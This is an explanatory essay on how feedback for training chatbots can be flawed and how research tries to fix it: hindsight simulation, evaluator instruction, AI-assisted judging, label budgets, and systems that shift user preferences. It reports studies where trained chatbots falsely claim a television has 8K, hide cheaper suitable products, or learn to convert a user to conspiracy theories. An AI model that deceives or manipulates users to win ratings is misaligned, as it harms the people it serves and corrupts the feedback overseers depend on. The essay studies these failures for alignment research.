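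Now suppose a world model generates the outcome without seeing the conversation. She gets an 8K television 20% of the time, whatever the chatbot claimed, so the purchase is worth −0.6 on average and the honest chatbot scores higher. A bolder lie doesn't help, because it can change what she buys but not whether the television is 8K.

### Training a shopping assistant

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advise people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products, though the listing sometimes left a feature out. The shopper had one essential requirement and had to ask about it. Her true utility was

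- 0 if she bought nothing,
- −1 if she bought a product that didn't meet her requirement, and
- the cheapest suitable price divided by the price she paid, if she bought a suitable one.

In one test, the shopper wanted the cheapest television with 8K. Television A had 8K for $1,860 and C had it for $1,438. B cost $1,010, but its listing didn't give a resolution. Buying C is worth 1, and buying A is worth 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. If B lacks 8K, buying it is worth −1. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that B had 8K, and the shopper bought it. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended C.

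The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 simulated the shoppers, generated the outcomes and judged which of two shops' chatbots had given better service, so no people took part in the training. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 trained with PPO on the shopping task.

| Feedback used in training | Average satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Average true utility |
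|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, large world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, chatbot's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback left shoppers almost perfectly satisfied, but their average score was −0.71, much worse than the 0 they would have got by buying nothing. No purchase scores below −1, so at least 71% of shoppers bought something unsuitable. Training with DPO gave a similar result (−0.51 with immediate feedback and 0.18 with hindsight). Hindsight training also raised a Llama 3 chatbot's average accuracy from 0.44 to 0.50 on tests for made-up facts that had nothing to do with shopping.

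In most of these runs, the simulation revealed whether the product the shopper bought met her requirement, but deliberately revealed nothing about the others. The chatbot could therefore gain by hiding information. One shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but a hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 one did. She bought it and it had the racks she wanted, so the simulated outcome gave her no reason to complain, although her utility was 0.81 instead of 1. Liang and colleagues report this as a failure of partial hindsight.

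### A test with real shoppers

In a study with 200 people, Liang and colleagues compared two Llama 3 chatbots, one trained on immediate feedback and one on hindsight feedback. They used ten shopping scenarios and randomly assigned ten people to each chatbot in each scenario. Each participant received a requirement for a product, asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the chatbot again, and chose whether to keep the product or return it.

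| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots got almost the same rating before people knew the outcome. A company that collected only those ratings could not have told which chatbot was misleading its customers.

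This is good evidence that hindsight training helps when advice is about checkable facts and the customer soon finds out whether it was right, but weaker evidence about advice in general. Participants had no money at stake and shopped for products that met requirements the researchers gave them. They tested only the finished chatbots, so the study doesn't establish what would happen if people gave the hindsight feedback during training. Liang and colleagues did check their simulated judge against people in ten further scenarios, with 30 people in each. The judge agreed with the majority every time, but ten scenarios are too few to rule out occasional disagreement.

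### How accurate does the simulation have to be?

Liang and colleagues claim that hindsight feedback helps even if the world model is inaccurate, because the world model's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot says. The last row of the first table supports this. The simulated outcomes were less accurate when the 7-billion-parameter chatbot's own model generated them, but true utility was still positive and only slightly lower than with the larger model.

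That experiment tested a weaker simulator, and a biased one could do more harm. Suppose the world model overestimates how often products have features missing from their listings, and gives the television an 80% chance of having 8K when the true chance is 20%. The simulated purchase is then worth 0.6 on average and the real one −0.6, so training rewards the chatbot for recommending the television. The chatbot can't change the world model's estimates, but over thousands of conversations it can learn which products the world model overrates. Keeping the simulator independent of the conversation therefore removes the reward for giving users false hopes, but the chatbot is still rewarded for exploiting the simulator's overestimates.

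The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator sees N steps of accurate consequences, the difference in return she bases her judgment on is off by at most γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards per step, where γ is the discount factor. If a step is a day, γ is 0.99 and the daily reward can vary by 1 point, the error is at most 73 points after 30 days and 2.5 after a year. A month would be long enough to evaluate a television, but it might be too short to reveal that a flattering chatbot has made other people seem tiring.

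Long simulations of people are also much harder to get right. The world model can look up a television's resolution, but if a woman asks whether to forgive her sister, it has to invent the sister's reaction. The evaluator would then be judging an invented outcome, and whoever built the world model would have a large influence on it.

### Teaching people how to compare

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) told people how to compare clips instead of giving them facts about the outcome. Some learning algorithms assume that people choose by partial return (the reward inside a clip), and others assume they choose by regret (how far each decision fell short of the best one). Evaluators normally don't know which rule the algorithm assumes, but if they followed it, the algorithm would interpret their choices correctly.

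Participants first learned the rules of a delivery game. A van usually lost a point for each move, gained 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination, and lost 50 if it hit a sheep. They then compared pairs of short clips. Because the researchers had set the points, they could calculate which clip each rule favoured. They tried three ways of getting people to follow a rule:

- They displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it. This isn't practical in real training, where nobody knows the reward yet.
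- They taught people to calculate the quantity, with practice pairs and feedback. In one version, people then judged clips from a different game, about a spaceship.
- They changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The others answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

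The table shows the share of choices that matched the rule, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teaching the rule | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teaching the rule, then changing the game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
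| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

People easily learned to follow partial return. Regret was harder to teach, partly because the control groups already followed it fairly closely. People who had to learn regret and then a second game also found it harder to focus than those who had learned partial return, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that tiredness was the reason.

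In most cases, rewards learned from the influenced choices led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from the control group's choices. The exception was teaching partial return in the original game, where people followed the rule much more closely but the learned rewards got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness: choices based on partial return often don't reveal a constant added to the reward at every step. So getting people to follow the learner's assumption helps only if choices that fit the assumption carry enough information to learn the reward.

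The effects of wording are also hard to predict. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider where the van ended up as well as its reward. The question had no significant effect of that kind, but it significantly shifted people towards choosing by regret.

These experiments were small, and the researchers removed 19 of 49 people from the main teaching experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment for failing checks on attention and understanding. The main statistical tests also treat each choice as a separate observation, although each person made about 50. The p-values therefore probably make the results look more certain than they are, especially for the change of question.

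### Is this influence too?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. Their experiments can't show that they succeeded, because participants judged by points the researchers had given them, not by their own values.

After the main teaching experiment, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for partial return. So people can learn to give answers they only half endorse, and the reward learner will treat those answers as what they want.

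With real values, the choice of rule could change what the chatbot learns to do. Suppose an evaluator compares two replies to a man who wants to stop gambling. One cheers him up, and the other persuades him to block his betting account, which he finds unpleasant. If the company asks her which reply has the better immediate outcome, she should pick the first, even if she thinks the second is much better for him. The data then exclude her expectations, as the learner requires, but those expectations are her main reason for preferring the second reply.

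Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that a company could ask people to judge outcomes and decisions separately, and keep the two sets of answers apart. Judging by outcomes shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and judging by decisions shows that buying the ticket was a mistake. A learner that knew which question people had answered could use both facts. The distinction matters little for most current chatbot training, because people compare single replies, where the two ways of judging usually agree. It would matter more for comparisons of long conversations or tasks with many steps.

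### Critiques and debates

An evaluator who lacks the time or skill to find a mistake could get help from another AI system that writes a critique pointing out possible faults. Alternatively, two AI systems could debate, arguing for different answers while a person decides which is right. If one falsely claims that a television has 8K, the other can quote the listing. Debate should therefore give the judge information that neither system would have provided alone, but it may also favour whichever system argues better.

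Early results were mixed, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) summarises several of them. CriticGPT, a 2024 system that wrote critiques, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. Debate improved judgements in studies from 2022 and 2023 only when the debaters knew something that the judge didn't. A 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, described in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024), was more hopeful. Judges whom the researchers had deliberately put at a disadvantage made better decisions when the debaters were more persuasive. All of these studies used models that are now old, and debaters a few generations from now might be able to persuade people of anything, not just the truth.

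### When assistance misleads

To study help with fact-checking, Jain and colleagues collected 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini and asked people whether each was accurate. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote was right 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7%.

People were still useful where the fact-checker had low confidence. It judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid judgements that agreed with the most common one. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide those 280 and the fact-checker decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

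The researchers then tried ten ways of helping people with the hard sentences. Showing them the fact-checker's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much. Showing them only the search results and the quotations it had selected worked better. This helped when the fact-checker was right, did no harm when it was wrong, and raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. People seem to benefit from evidence as long as they have to draw their own conclusions from it.

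As people got better with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that suggested an answer began to make them less accurate than they were without help. A company that tested an assistant on new evaluators could therefore end up harming the judgement of its experienced ones.

A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), found a similar problem. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI system's plan was safe or its statement deceptive. In one condition, Claude Sonnet suggested up to three answers with reasons. In another, Gemini split the question into parts, answered those where its confidence was high and left the rest to the person. Groups of three people then voted, and were right on 62.5% of questions without help, 61.7% with the suggested answers and 64.5%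 with the divided questions.

Which questions people got right changed a lot, though these averages don't show it. The table applies the study's percentages to 1,000 questions for which Sonnet suggests answers.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Without help | With suggested answers |
|---|---|---|
| People right, Sonnet right | 498 | 546 |
| People right, Sonnet wrong | 127 | 71 |
| People right in total | 625 | 617 |

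The total hardly changed, but people corrected Sonnet's mistakes only a little over half as often. Gemini's help had a similar effect. On questions that Gemini alone got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, even though their overall accuracy rose.

This is a serious problem if the judgements are for training, because the purpose of asking people is to catch mistakes that the AI system can't catch itself. Evaluators who share an assistant's mistakes will approve those mistakes in the outputs they judge, and training will make the mistakes more common. If the assistant and the chatbot in training come from the same company, they may well share many mistakes.

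Some of the worst results were on factual questions, where suggested answers lowered accuracy on one set by 26.3 points. The assistant had no access to a search engine for that set, so part of the drop may be due to poor suggestions rather than to the use of suggestions itself. On unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with suggested answers and to 84.9% with divided questions. But both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness.

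The researchers had tried to keep people from simply deferring to Sonnet by showing its suggestions in random order and hiding how confident it was in each. Yet when Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another suggestion was right, people who chose one of the suggestions picked the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about deception and 16% on a set about values. People may find a wrong answer convincing for the same reasons the model ranked it first. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons between conditions are observational, so the assistance may not have caused all of the difference.

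Advice can also make evaluators agree for the wrong reason. In a four-person trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), reviewers read the same AI-written critique of a scientific paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to establish anything, but the example illustrates why a company shouldn't take agreement among assisted evaluators as proof of accuracy. If they all rely on the same advice, adding more evaluators doesn't average out its errors.

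### A few careful labels and many cheap ones

A company could also pay for better judgements. An expert with an hour to spare may find the security hole that a hurried evaluator misses, but her label costs much more. In Xing's model of attention, a label given with a tenth of the attention is worth about a hundredth as much, so it would be a bad bargain even at a tenth of the price. But that calculation assumes that labels are the only source of information about which of two answers is better. A language model already encodes a great deal of knowledge, and a cheap label may be enough to pick out what is relevant.

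Mallen and Belrose measured this trade-off on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence is a sensible continuation of a story. They priced a correct label at $1 and a cheap, less reliable one at $0.10. A very small language model, Qwen 1.5 with half a billion parameters, supplied the cheap labels. They trained a larger model, Llama 3 8B, first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones, and looked for the best way to divide each budget between the two. The numbers of labels in the table follow from the prices and the best share of cheap labels.

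| Budget | Cheap labels | Correct labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 650 | 0 | 70% |
| $257 | about 1,220 | about 135 | 77% |
| $1,025 | about 420 | about 980 | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0 | 4,097 | 87% |

With $65, the company should buy only cheap labels, because 65 correct ones are too few to train on. With $257, it should spend a little under half the money on cheap labels. These teach the model roughly what the task is, but each one adds less than the last, and after about 1,200 the rest of the money is better spent on correct labels. With $4,097, the company can afford enough correct labels to do without the cheap ones.

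Making better use of what the model already knows can also save money. Putting two labelled examples in each prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75% with a $65 budget. Larger models also seem to need fewer correct labels. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy on a test of general knowledge with ten examples, though Mallen and Belrose warn that its earlier training may have made that test unusually easy. If this pattern holds, a company training a large model would often do best to buy a few very good labels.

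It's unclear how far this applies to people's comparisons. The cheap labels came from a model trained on 8,000 correct answers, which the budgets leave out. Its mistakes may also differ from those of hurried people. Suppose most evaluators prefer a program with a hidden security hole because it is tidier. The first stage of training would then teach the model to prefer tidy, insecure programs, and the second stage would have to reverse this with perhaps a hundred careful labels. Mallen and Belrose didn't test that case.

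Which comparisons the experts check could matter as much as how many they check. Mallen and Belrose used the correct labels on the questions where the model was least certain after the first stage. At $257, this gave 79% accuracy instead of 77%, a difference no larger than the usual variation between runs. This method could backfire if people share a bias, because a model that has learned the bias from thousands of consistent labels will be confident about the pairs where it is wrong. Having experts repeat a random sample of the cheap comparisons would find ordinary mistakes less efficiently, but the sample would include some of those pairs.

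## Which preferences should count when information or influence changes them?

Simulated outcomes, fact-checkers and expert labels are all meant to reveal what people would choose if they knew enough and nobody manipulated them. This target is clear for the shopper who wants an 8K television, because telling her whether the set has 8K doesn't change what she wants. But information can change what people want, and so can the chatbot that supplies it. Suppose a woman would forgive her sister if a chatbot first reminded her of their childhood, but not if it first reminded her of their quarrel. It isn't obvious that she has an informed preference for the chatbot to discover.

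### Informed preferences

In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's manifest preferences, which they show in their behaviour, from their true preferences. True preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a suitable state of mind. A diner who orders fish soup without knowing that the fish is spoiled has a manifest preference for the soup but not a true one. In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant information. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton suggested that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want. For example, a fully informed traveller would not need a map herself, but she would want her uninformed self to carry one.

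One objection is that we can't decide which information is "relevant" without some prior idea of what ought to affect a person's choice. For example, vivid details of how the kitchen gutted the fish might put a diner off the dish for life without showing that it was bad for her.

The order in which people get information can also affect their preferences. A student who spends a trial year as a musician may then find law dull, but if she tries law first, a musician's income may frighten her. A fully informed student would have had both experiences, but she would still have had one of them first. In the 1990s the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned whether any single person could take in and fairly compare all the lives open to her.

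Even if she could, an idealised self who had vividly experienced every possible life might be so unlike the student that her tastes would be no guide to what would suit the student. Railton's version avoids part of this problem, because the informed self only gives advice. But the student may still reasonably ask why she should take advice from someone so unlike her.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add a practical difficulty. To learn someone's "true reward function", a company would have to correct her biased feedback or put her in a state where her feedback was unbiased. Correcting the feedback is difficult because of the theorem that behaviour alone can't separate values from mistakes, and nobody knows how to put her in an unbiased state. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that each person has a single true reward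 function.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden made a similar charge against behavioural economists in 2016. Suppose a cafeteria customer takes cake when cake is at the front, and fruit when fruit is at the front. An economist who wants to "purify" the customer's preferences has to say which he would take if position had no effect on him. But correct reasoning may not favour either. They argued that economists who assume there is an answer are imagining an inner rational agent with a full set of preferences, trapped inside a psychology that keeps making errors.

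This objection is a good one against purifying a choice between cake and fruit, but it is weaker for the television. The shopper asked for 8K and the chatbot told her something false, so we can say she made a mistake without imagining an inner agent. Informed preferences are therefore a reasonable target when people already know what they want and lack a fact, but they are much less well defined when the information would help form the preference.

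### Preferences that depend on the question

Some preferences don't seem to exist until someone asks about them. In experiments that began around 1970, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles, one with a good chance of a modest prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Suppose the choice is between a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90, each worth $9 on average. People often choose the safer gamble but ask a higher price for the riskier one. A learner would infer that they prefer the safer gamble if it received their choices, but the riskier one if it received their prices.

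*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews many such findings. For example, people think better of a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the probabilities are the same. Making a choice also often leads people to value the option they chose more and the rejected one less, mainly when their initial preference was weak. An evaluator comparing two replies on a subject she has never considered may therefore be forming her preference as she chooses.

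This is awkward for RLHF, which assumes that human preferences exist and can all be measured, according to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023). The paper notes that a minority of economists consider preferences prohibitively hard to measure, partly because people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, a smoker may wish she didn't want cigarettes, but asking her to choose between two cigarettes won't reveal this.

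Constructed preferences aren't necessarily arbitrary. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a choice is still evidence of what they care about. On this view, the gambler cares about both a likely win and a large one, but hasn't settled how much of one to trade for the other.

### Impulsive and considered choices

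A person's preferences can also conflict when nothing has changed them. A guest at a party may eat nearly all the chips in front of her while hoping the host won't refill the bowl. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models users of online platforms as having the same kind of conflict, between an impulsive self that reacts only to the current item and a considered self that looks ahead.

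Suppose she is watching short videos. Each is worth v on average to her considered self until she has had enough, and she gives up something else worth W to watch it. After each video, her considered self still wants more with probability q. With probability p, the video also appeals to her impulsive self, and she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness".

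Her session has two phases. She first watches an average of 1/(1 − q) videos that she wants to watch, each with a net value of v − W. She then watches an average of p/(1 − p) more because she can't stop, and each of these costs her W. So

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected welfare of a visit is negative, her considered self keeps her off the platform. The table shows what happens when the platform makes its videos more moreish but no better, with v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

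| Moreishness (p) | Average videos watched | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that took longer sessions as a sign of happier users would see steady progress until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the value of p that gives the longest sessions always gives the user zero welfare.

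The platform couldn't detect the problem from session length alone. If it had instead held her considered interest for longer, by raising q from 0.9 to about 0.93 with p at zero, she would also have watched 15 videos on average, but her welfare would have been 7.5.

Moreishness isn't always bad, either. Suppose more moreish videos are also more enjoyable, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. Her welfare then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, so up to that point a platform that maximised engagement would be helping her. After that, her welfare falls while sessions keep getting longer, until they average almost 19 videos and are worth nothing to her.

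In the model, the platform wants to make its users happy, so the harm comes only from misreading their behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume, without trying to prove it, that the considered self is right. That assumption won't suit everyone. A student who plans to revise until midnight every night may be better off if she spends an hour of that time watching videos. The videos also don't change her tastes in this model, although real ones might.

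### A decision process with changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues study systems that change what people want. Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Their dynamic-reward version adds cognitive states, written θ, which include everything in a person that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), which scores taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next state and cognitive state, so the system's actions can change the person as well as the world.

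In their main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Seeing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and if the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Natural Bob gives 10 points to a step without conspiracy theories and −100 to a step with them, even for times when he would believe them. Conspiracy-theorist Bob gives −100 to a step without them and 100 to a step with them. The table shows the totals over ten steps if Bob starts in his natural state.

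| What the system does | Natural Bob's total | Conspiracy-theorist Bob's total | Total if Bob scores each step as he is at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shows them | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Always shows them | −1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

The two Bobs disagree about which policy is best. Carroll and colleagues call a process normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

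The last column shows how a learner that assumes fixed preferences goes wrong. Suppose a recommender system collects Bob's reaction at each step and learns to maximise the sum. If it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, it loses 100 points on the first step, while he still objects, and then gains 100 points on each later step instead of 10. Over three or more steps, this gives a higher total than leaving him as he is. The engineers never told the system to change Bob, but they treated all his reactions as coming from one reward function, so changing him counts as another way to get a higher score.

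Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for deterministic processes in which a person can change once, irreversibly. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Planning over a shorter period removes this incentive but can create another. For example, clickbait gets a click now but makes readers distrust the site later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead won't.

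Gaining 100 points a step from conspiracy theories would show that Bob is better off with them only if a point for natural Bob were worth the same as a point for the other Bob, and the feedback doesn't establish that. If natural Bob learned that the later points would outweigh his, he could raise his objection from −100 to −10,000. The other Bob could then raise his own score, and so on without end.

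### Eight candidate objectives

A company that accepts that preferences change must still tell the system whose evaluation to maximise. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, and the table shows the best policy under each in three of their examples. In the first, Bob starts in his natural state. In the second, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life, and the system can push him into it. In the third, the system gives a reader either clickbait or ordinary news. Where several policies tie, the table shows the worst.

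| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | The person at the start | Leave him alone | Push him | Clickbait |
| Real-time | The person at each step | Convert him | Leave him alone | News until the last step |
| Myopic | The person now, one step ahead only | Leave him alone | Push him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, with no change to how preferences develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
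| Final | The person at the end | Convert him | Push him until the last step | News |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been without the system | Leave him alone | Push him | Clickbait |
| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen in advance | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

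**Initial evaluation** scores a system by the person's starting preferences, but the system can still have reason to change them. In Derek's case, what he wants at the start leads to a life that changes him. The system would push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would score every step at −10. This objective can also lock people into their starting preferences. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the company learned his reward, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and would convert him back if he ever changed his mind. Relearning his reward later might not help, since he would give the same answers.

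**Current evaluation.** The real-time objective counts Derek's misery but rewards converting Bob. Its myopic version doesn't reward converting Bob, because one step is too short for the conversion to increase reward, but it leads to clickbait for the reader and does nothing to help Bob if he already believes the theories. The constrained version allows only policies that let people's preferences develop as they would have without the system, a rule that would stop a tutor from making a pupil fond of mathematics. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy it allows is doing nothing.

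**Final evaluation** is the most permissive objective, because it ignores the objections of the person's earlier selves. Converting Bob earns a higher score even in a single step, since the converted Bob awards 100 points and the natural Bob would have awarded 10. Carroll and colleagues think that standard RLHF for chatbots resembles this objective, because evaluators judge a reply after reading it, when it may have already persuaded them. Hindsight feedback has a similar weakness. It protects a shopper from false claims about a television, but if a chatbot changes what someone values, the feedback comes from the changed person.

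**Other evaluations.** The natural-shifts objective lets the standard change over time, but only as it would have changed without the system. Without the system, Derek would have kept longing to be a poet, so the system still pushes him. The privileged objective covers the informed-preference view, since a company could choose the reward function of a fully informed Derek. This works if the company chooses well, but it leaves open the original question of how to choose.

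ParetoUD, short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person could come to have. The system may choose such a policy only if no other policy does better on one of those reward functions without doing worse on another. This permits some influence. In one example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. The system may persuade him to aim for three so that he drinks two.

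Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing in real situations, because doing nothing always satisfies it. This slightly overstates the problem, since doing nothing always passes the first condition but fails the second if some policy is better by one reward function and worse by none, as in Charlie's case. Still, an action is ruled out if even one version of the person objects to it, and in most cases of influence worth arguing about, at least one would. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define for a system that has to show people something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues had to choose ordinary news as the default, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

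Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a ninth objective would do better. They describe an AI personal trainer that can nudge Diana to exercise. When she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once a nudge has energised her, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. Because these are exactly Bob's numbers, any formula that uses only the states, actions and rewards must treat the two cases alike, yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone.

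A company could describe the cases more fully, by recording that Diana hired the trainer or that the theories are false, but somebody would then have to decide which of these facts justify the influence. The examples show that even perfect knowledge of every preference a person could have wouldn't settle what to do. They are tiny and Carroll and colleagues invented the numbers, so they don't show how often real systems face such conflicts.

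### Standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant. They accept that relying on informed preferences can work when people's preferences change through learning. But preferences also drift, adapt to oppressive conditions, or change deliberately, as when someone practises an art in order to appreciate it. The later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones, so we can't choose between them on that basis.

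They propose to train AI systems to meet standards that suit their role. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make it without pretending to know which option is best. It puts the person's values ahead of their immediate requests, lets those values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm other people. Such a standard could forbid a recommender from converting Bob, even if he might be grateful afterwards.

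This would change current practice less than it seems to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that evaluators usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would like to receive it themselves, so their choices are already evidence about a standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think learning a numerical reward is fine for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people are willing to trade cost against comfort.

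However, standards don't make evaluators better informed. Someone who misses a security hole will misjudge whether a program meets the standard, just as she would misjudge whether she prefers it. Standards also need updating. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that preference training optimises for preferences as they were when the company collected its data, while users and the world keep changing. People's judgements about good assistance, if collected only once, would become outdated in the same way.

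The more basic reply is that someone has to choose the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree, and want everyone affected to negotiate them on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. They suggest that where people can't agree, we use the norms people would hypothetically agree to, or let each group run its own system if this does little harm to others. But whoever works out the hypothetical agreement must decide how informed and reasonable the imagined negotiators are, which raises the difficulties with idealised preferences again, now for a whole society.

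They can fairly answer that people agree on rules more easily than on a ranking of all outcomes. Users who would never agree about politics could probably agree that a chatbot mustn't hide a failed booking. But real negotiations happen less often than the proposal requires, and companies may end up setting the rules. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, calls on each organisation to define its own criteria for separating legitimate influence from unacceptable manipulation, and to monitor its systems against them. A platform that earns more from longer sessions would then set the limits on its own influence.

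### Telling influence from manipulation

A standard that forbids manipulation also needs a definition of manipulation. Several publications from the past year offer one, and most define it by how the influence works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments, with manipulation, which works without the person's full awareness or understanding. It lists distinguishing the two as an open problem. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or depreciating someone's capacity to reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) contrasts reasons that a person can consciously evaluate with influence that is often covert or exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses.

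These definitions handle flattery and hidden errors well. They are harder to apply to Bob, who may read every argument for a conspiracy theory with full attention and find it convincing. The word "deliberately" is also a problem, because training can make misleading replies more common without the developer or the model intending it. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the question of how to evaluate influence that no identifiable human intention explains. A company could drop intention from the definition and test only whether the chatbot's influence depends on the user not noticing it.

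Another approach is to consider whose interests the influence serves. According to *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a study of robots that adapt to their users, influence can be ethical if it helps people towards their own aims, they can see it happening, and they know enough to refuse it. Diana's trainer could meet all these conditions if she had hired it to nudge her and could switch it off. But a system can also change those aims. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this "preference laundering" when the system gradually shifts people's wishes towards its own ends while appearing to serve them. To detect this, a company would need a record of what users wanted before the system influenced them, and a reason to give those earlier wishes priority.

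Kanwal and Tran build the distinction into the training problem. Their system would maximise an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to constraints on how it changes her. One constraint is inner coherence. At each step the system measures how far her short-term wants, practical goals, commitments and values favour different actions, and the discounted total of this conflict must stay below a tolerance. Another is reflective endorsement, which requires that her dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by the preferences she has at the end, also stay below a tolerance.

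Carroll and colleagues' example of Alice shows how a system could satisfy both constraints in the wrong way. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant instead soothes her worries about her health until she enjoys fast food without guilt. Her preferences are now more coherent because her wants no longer conflict with her goals, and she is content when she looks back. The reflective constraint relies on the same final evaluation that made converting Bob acceptable.

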